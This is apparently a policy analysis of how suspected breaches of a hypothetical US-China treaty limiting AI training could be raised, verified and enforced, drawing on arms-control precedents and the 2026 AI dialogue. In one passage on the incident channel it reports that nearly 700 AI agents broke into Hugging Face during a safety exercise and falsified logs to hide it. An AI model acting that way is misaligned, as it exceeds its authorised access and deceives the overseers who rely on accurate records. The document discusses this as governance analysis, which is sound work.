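The first two steps resemble the SALT commission's process and also cover "ambiguous situations" as well as alleged violations. The deadlines are an improvement, since Soviet replies sometimes took months. A state could also request an inspection under Article X without waiting for an explanation. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council raised the limit. In 24 hours, a state could stop a training run and delete files, but it would have difficulty removing thousands of chips unseen.

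### The accused state's veto

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would approve inspections by consensus. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory, a finding that it had broken the agreement, or any penalty. Even if it agreed to an inspection, it could reject the inspectors, because the accused state must approve the team.

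Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty's inspections are much harder to stop. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

The veto may be necessary to get the United States and China to join. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to accept the agreement only if it serves their national security and economic interests. Neither country would readily let the other send inspectors into a military data centre. The procedure could still work against a third country that both suspected, but it is weakest in disputes between the United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development.

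Letting each side demand a fixed number of inspections without the Council's approval would be simpler than changing the Council's voting rules or membership, since the limit of 20 a year already offers some protection against harassment. If the accused had to abstain, a council of two would leave the accuser to judge its own case. Adding members would create more vetoes unless the consensus rule also changed. The agreement could also discourage refusals to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could treat a refusal as a sign of cheating, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a violation in its own right.

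### Action without the Council

A government that failed to get an inspection could still act under Article XII. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement may take "Protective Actions" without the Council's approval. These include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in urgent cases, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have vetoes. Other members promise not to retaliate against measured action. The Council reviews each case, but the United States or China could veto any criticism of an attack it had carried out.

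The draft also blurs the line between technical and serious violations by treating any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. A company that slightly exceeded 10²⁴ operations could in principle expose its country to attack, although the response must be necessary and proportionate. A government that discovers an illegal run can reduce this danger by halting it and reporting it to the technical body, as the draft requires. The government could then correct the breach without admitting to deliberate cheating, much as the Soviet Union did in 1976 when it fell behind in dismantling launchers.

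The threat of military strikes may be a weaker deterrent than it seems. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. China has them and might doubt that the United States would bomb one of its data centres over a suspected training run. Sanctions are a more believable threat, but the draft does not commit any government to imposing them.

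### Publicity and the role of leaders

The draft requires a member to publish information only when it takes protective action. When the action starts, or as soon as security permits, the member must publish the action's purpose, the activities and assets it targets, and the conditions under which it will stop. The member does not have to publish its evidence. The public could therefore first learn of a dispute when an attack begins, and have no way to judge the accusation.

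Before that stage, the draft neither requires nor forbids a public charge. Officials must protect secrets, but the draft has no rule like the SALT commission's to keep all the proceedings private. The accuser could publish its suspicion on the first day or keep it from the public for years. The head of the technical body can release information if doing so may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. That power appears in an article about testing AI models, so it is unclear whether it covers a suspected breach. The United States and China can also veto the body's decisions, which would make it difficult to publish evidence against either of them.

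The dispute procedure does not mention presidents or prime ministers, or specify how senior a country's Council representative must be. Scher and colleagues do suggest a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders as an early step towards a treaty, followed by secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. But under the draft, a complaint could end up with the people responsible for the suspected project, as Gorbachev's inquiry into germ weapons did. A leader would also have only five days to get a second opinion before the clarification was due.

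### Where the verification studies stop

Much of the technical work on AI agreements covers how to detect a breach but not how to respond to one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left enforcement and the handling of non-compliance to future research, and Scher and Thiergart also excluded enforcement from their study. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten compared the technical mechanisms in eight proposals, but not the institutions that would settle disputes and penalise violations. Meanwhile, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal a data centre under the sea. Iklé criticised the test-ban debate for the same focus on detecting violations over responding to them.

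Some proposals do name penalties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips would need to operate, making chips shut themselves down, or restricting trade. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes schemes in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt AI development by withholding them. This would make a response quick and fairly certain, but a false alarm could shut down compliant data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such enforcement. If the accused state were one of them, it could again veto the response.

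Baker and colleagues go further than most on what to do about ambiguous evidence. In an appendix, they list responses in order of severity:

- ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent consultative commission;
- investigate the suspected site or organisation more intensively;
- use more intrusive checks, which might eventually include reading the accused state's code;
- demand that some or all of its AI clusters shut down during the investigation;
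- impose part of a penalty, or impose the whole penalty with some probability.

The last response is meant to deter a state from a series of breaches that are each too ambiguous to justify full punishment. For example, a state might gain 10 from each of five breaches, where the full penalty for each is 30 and the accuser is only 40 per cent sure of any one. If the accuser waits for proof, the cheater gains 50 unpunished. If the accuser imposes 40 per cent of the penalty each time, the cheater loses 12 per breach and ends up 10 worse off overall. But an innocent state whose conduct looked equally suspicious would also lose 12 each time.

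These options would give governments responses between requesting clarification and launching an air strike, but Baker and colleagues do not specify who should learn of the suspicion at each stage. Two officials could keep a request for clarification between themselves, but a trade penalty or data-centre closures would be hard to hide.

Publicity would matter more in an agreement without shared keys. Finke assumes that the great powers would then face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, a cheater would suffer very little from a breach that the accuser kept private, and the accuser's main leverage would be the threat to reveal it.

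## How a suspected AI breach could be raised between the United States and China

The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI training. In 2026 they began an official dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. If they did agree on limits, the dialogue or the channel would be the obvious place to raise a first suspicion of a breach, although neither government designed them for that.

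### Talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

After a summit in California in 2023, the two governments sent delegations to Geneva in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Four participants told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls. In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Donald Trump's administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

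Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to hold an official dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats had led the earlier effort, but trade negotiators were now coordinating the talks. An analysis from Fudan University attributes this to the fact that they already met often. The two governments held the first round in September during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired it.

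Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the two leaders endorsed the dialogue and agreed to set up the incident channel. The White House did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

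Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

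Trump said he did not raise the Jensen Huang case with Xi, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Huang had just resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia over his relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. The US government is also investigating possible chip smuggling in the case. China has called the spying claims groundless. The case was probably the closest thing to a compliance dispute that the two leaders could have discussed, because a hidden data centre would need undeclared chips.

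The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as upcoming. It is unclear whether the two sides met.

### Why accusations need a different channel

The incident channel is for accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that either side might use it when an autonomous AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If American agents did this to a Chinese hospital, both governments would want to exchange facts quickly, the United States to show that it had not ordered an attack and China to get help stopping the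 agents.

In a compliance dispute, the accused may have good reason to deny the accusation, and the accuser wants to hide how it got its evidence. Triolo says governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents to them. That may work for accidents, but a company that is secretly breaking a training limit will not report itself, particularly if its government approved the work.

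Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that either government could easily assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天, proposes that the two countries agree on which incidents governments must report, how soon, and what happens if they do not. Under such rules, failing to report an accident would be a breach, and the two sides would need somewhere to argue about it.

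Using one channel for both accusations and accident warnings could endanger the warnings. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If China reacted the same way to an accusation about AI training, both countries would lose their means of reporting accidents. The SALT commission combined complaints with routine business, which made complaints easier to raise, but it met for weeks at a time and was not an emergency line.

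The trade talks are also an awkward place to raise a suspected breach. Negotiators might drop a well-founded complaint to save a tariff deal, and a quarrel over tariffs could stop them discussing compliance at all. However, they can offer something in return for compliance, such as licences to buy chips.

### Suspicion of limits

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They have some reason for suspicion, because the United States already restricts the chips China can buy. On 1 December 2026, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI with new rules on advanced semiconductors and remote access to overseas computing power, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Asia Times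 (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators had argued before the September summit that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have also defended the dialogue as giving Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that might be more likely to take a compliance question for an attempt to gather intelligence, as American officials did with Russia's questions about the 9M729.

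Trump has the opposite suspicion. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, suspects that China is more interested in the most advanced AI than its officials claim. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says some Americans wonder whether China's stated focus on practical applications conceals a programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". Most insiders do not believe this, but many other Americans would readily believe a leaked report of a secret Chinese data centre.

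These suspicions make an agreement unlikely any time soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the new dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

### A hypothetical hidden data centre

Suppose that the United States and China have nevertheless agreed to ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. American intelligence then suggests that a hidden site in China contains 10,000 H100-equivalents. At full rated speed they would reach the limit in about 28 hours, but chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of rated speed:

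10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (3.96 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 253,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

At the same efficiency, 16 chips would need about five years. The table shows how much computing the hidden site could do during some of the delays in earlier disputes and during the time Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows for a private answer.

| Delay | Length | Operations at the hidden site | Multiple of the limit |
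|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for clarification in the draft treaty | 5 days | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 |
| Soviet reply about the Kamchatka radar | 11 days | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 |
| Public charge over Fordow to the inspectors' first visit | 31 days | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 |
| First protest over the 9M729 to the public charge | 14 months | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | About 150 |
| Discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar to the promise to dismantle it | Over 6 years | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | About 770 |

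A small violation could therefore be over before the accused state had to reply. Larger training runs leave more time, since one of 10²⁶ operations would take this site more than nine months. A violation would also be hard to undo. The Soviet Union demolished its radar in view of American satellites, but a trained model consists of files that its owner can copy, and nobody could confirm that every copy had been deleted.

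What the accuser would have to prove would depend on what the agreement prohibited. If it limited only training, the hidden chips would be suspicious but would not by themselves prove a violation, because they might be running finished models for ordinary customers. The United States would have to prove that they were being used for training. If both sides also had to declare every large cluster, it would need to prove only that the undeclared chips were there. The ABM Treaty's rule on where radars could stand had the same advantage, since a radar's location could be enough to show a violation.

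### Three ways to raise the suspicion

Assume that the American evidence consists of an engineer's testimony and an intercepted message about the site's electricity supply.

The effect of a private query depends largely on its wording. If American officials ask about undeclared computing somewhere in a province, they reveal little but make it easy for China to give a vague reply. If they name the building, China can investigate properly, but its security services can also start looking for the engineer. Asking about several sites at once would help disguise the source. The query would alarm only the officials who received it and the people running the site. China could reply that a company had failed to declare a commercial data centre, and invite the Americans to visit. It could also deny everything or wait until the run had finished.

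A call from Trump to Xi would show that Washington took the evidence seriously. Unlike a trade negotiator, Xi could order the army to open a military site. But the call might alarm Chinese commanders, who could expect a cyberattack or an air strike to follow. Xi might also promise to look into it and then rely on the people who built the site, as Gorbachev did with germ weapons. If he denied the charge himself, China would find it harder to admit the breach later. Trump could not wait for a summit to raise the matter. He and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and planned to meet again in mid-December. Even in the shortest gap between those meetings, about four weeks, the site could complete nine runs of 10²⁴ operations.

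A public charge would show other would-be cheaters some of what American intelligence can detect. Investors, allies, Congress and rival AI companies would hear it at once, and some might demand action before anyone had checked the evidence. But publicity could also strengthen the case, because outside analysts could examine satellite pictures and chip sales, and other employees might come forward. China could call the charge a pretext for new chip controls or accuse an American laboratory in return. It could also show journalists a data centre running ordinary software. This would prove as little as Russia's display of the 9M729's container, because visitors cannot tell by looking at chips what the chips were running the week before.

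### How an AI dispute would differ from a nuclear one

The table lists the main differences. The judgements about which approach each favours are inferences from the earlier disputes.

| Feature of an AI dispute | Likely effect | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| A run can finish within days | A cheater gains a lot from slow talks | Early publicity, if the accused stalls |
| Companies run many of the sites | A government can blame a company and correct the breach without admitting fault | Privacy |
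| The same chips do legal and illegal work | A first suspicion is more likely to be wrong | Privacy |
| Evidence may come from hacking or insiders | Publishing it may end the access or identify the witness | Privacy |
| Cheaters can learn from exposure | The next site will be smaller or better hidden | Privacy |
| Rival companies and states may react | They may demand to exceed the limit too | Privacy |
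| Markets react to accusations | An innocent company may suffer, but a guilty one has a reason to comply | Either |
| Employees and suppliers may know about the site | A public charge may bring out new witnesses | Publicity |

Most of these features favour private handling, but speed could outweigh the others. If an accuser spends months protecting a source, it may preserve only its ability to observe the next violation.

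The excuse that a company acted alone is useful only if the government is willing to use it. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American AI models, which means using a model's outputs to train a cheaper imitation, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. In July, after US officials publicly threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese AI companies over distillation, China's commerce ministry defended the companies and accused Washington of using "fabricated grounds". China had not signed any agreement against distillation, so it had less reason to investigate than it would have under a treaty. Even so, public threats against companies can draw their government into the dispute.

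The market reaction to a public accusation might hurt the wrong targets. The Los Angeles Times put OpenAI's value in May at nearly $800 billion and that of leading listed Chinese AI companies at about $20 billion. A company that depends on investors and foreign customers could lose both within hours of an accusation, whether or not it was true. A secret military laboratory may be doing much more dangerous work, but it has no share price that could fall.

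A cheater could also learn from exposure to divide its chips among smaller sites. Ten sites of 1,000 chips would each draw roughly a megawatt, far too little for satellites to find them reliably. Each site alone would need about 29 days to reach the limit. The cheater would therefore be much harder to catch, but it would lose time unless it could train one model across several sites.

American companies would add to the danger of a race. If they learned that a Chinese rival had broken the limit, they could argue that complying had put the United States at a disadvantage, and Trump has already said that the country will not be "putting on brakes". Secrecy would keep the companies and the public from knowing about that disadvantage while officials try to end the breach, but it would not remove it.

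### Options for a compliance channel

The draft treaty published by Scher and colleagues includes fixed deadlines for private answers. A deadline makes stalling obvious, but a state can meet it with an empty denial. Honest officials may also need more than five days to find out what a company or the army has been doing.

The accused country could shut down the suspected chips while it prepares its answer. Baker and colleagues include a temporary shutdown among possible responses to ambiguous evidence. Idling 10,000 chips for five days would waste 1.2 million chip-hours, or $2.4 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. That is a small cost for a government, but a rival could disrupt legal work by complaining repeatedly, so the agreement would need to limit the number of complaints. The accuser would also need power readings or other proof that the chips had stopped, and the accused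 would have to acknowledge the site before providing that proof.

The idea of automatic publication after a missed deadline is an inference from the earlier cases. In 1990 George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher had strong diplomatic reasons to keep the Soviet germ weapons programme quiet, and the Soviet government probably knew it. If a treaty required publication, the accused state could not rely on the accuser's other interests to keep a dispute secret. American law already requires an annual public report on compliance, but the hypothetical site could complete about 125 runs in a year.

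The rule could discourage governments from making complaints, because they might not want to start the deadline. It could also expose a source. Publishing only the date and subject of the unanswered question would reduce that risk, but the public would then have an accusation without evidence, as it did over the 9M729 in 2014. Somebody would also have to decide whether a reply that arrived on time had answered the question.

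The treaty could also require each side to pass any serious complaint it receives to its own leader's office within a day, along with the accuser's evidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an AI incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Gorbachev's failed inquiry into germ weapons suggests that the same should apply to suspected breaches, though this is an inference. Leaders would soon ignore such complaints if they received too many, so the rule would have to exclude minor ones.

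The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile also suggests that the United States and China could usefully agree on evidence formats in advance. The United States and Russia had no agreed standard for proving the missile's range, and Russia could reject whatever it received. Washington and Beijing could decide, for example, what power readings, chip serial numbers or computer logs would oblige the accused to admit inspectors. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) describes unofficial talks in which experts from both countries worked through specific scenarios and compared their terms for "loss of control". They could rehearse a suspected breach in the same way. The main objection is that a cheater would learn which traces to avoid leaving. The agreed formats might also exclude an insider's testimony, even though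 it could be the best evidence available.

A neutral technical panel could examine secret evidence and publish only its conclusion. This is an inference from the IAEA's work at Fordow. The closest published proposal is the technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but that body would have to share everything it received with both Washington and Beijing. A neutral panel would need to withhold the evidence from the accused country, which would then complain, with some justification, that it could not answer a case it had not seen.

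Both governments would also have to accept the experts as impartial, which would be difficult because many of the best-qualified people have worked for the companies under suspicion. The Trump administration would probably object to any international body. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He might find a panel of only Americans and Chinese easier to accept, but it could split evenly on every serious case.
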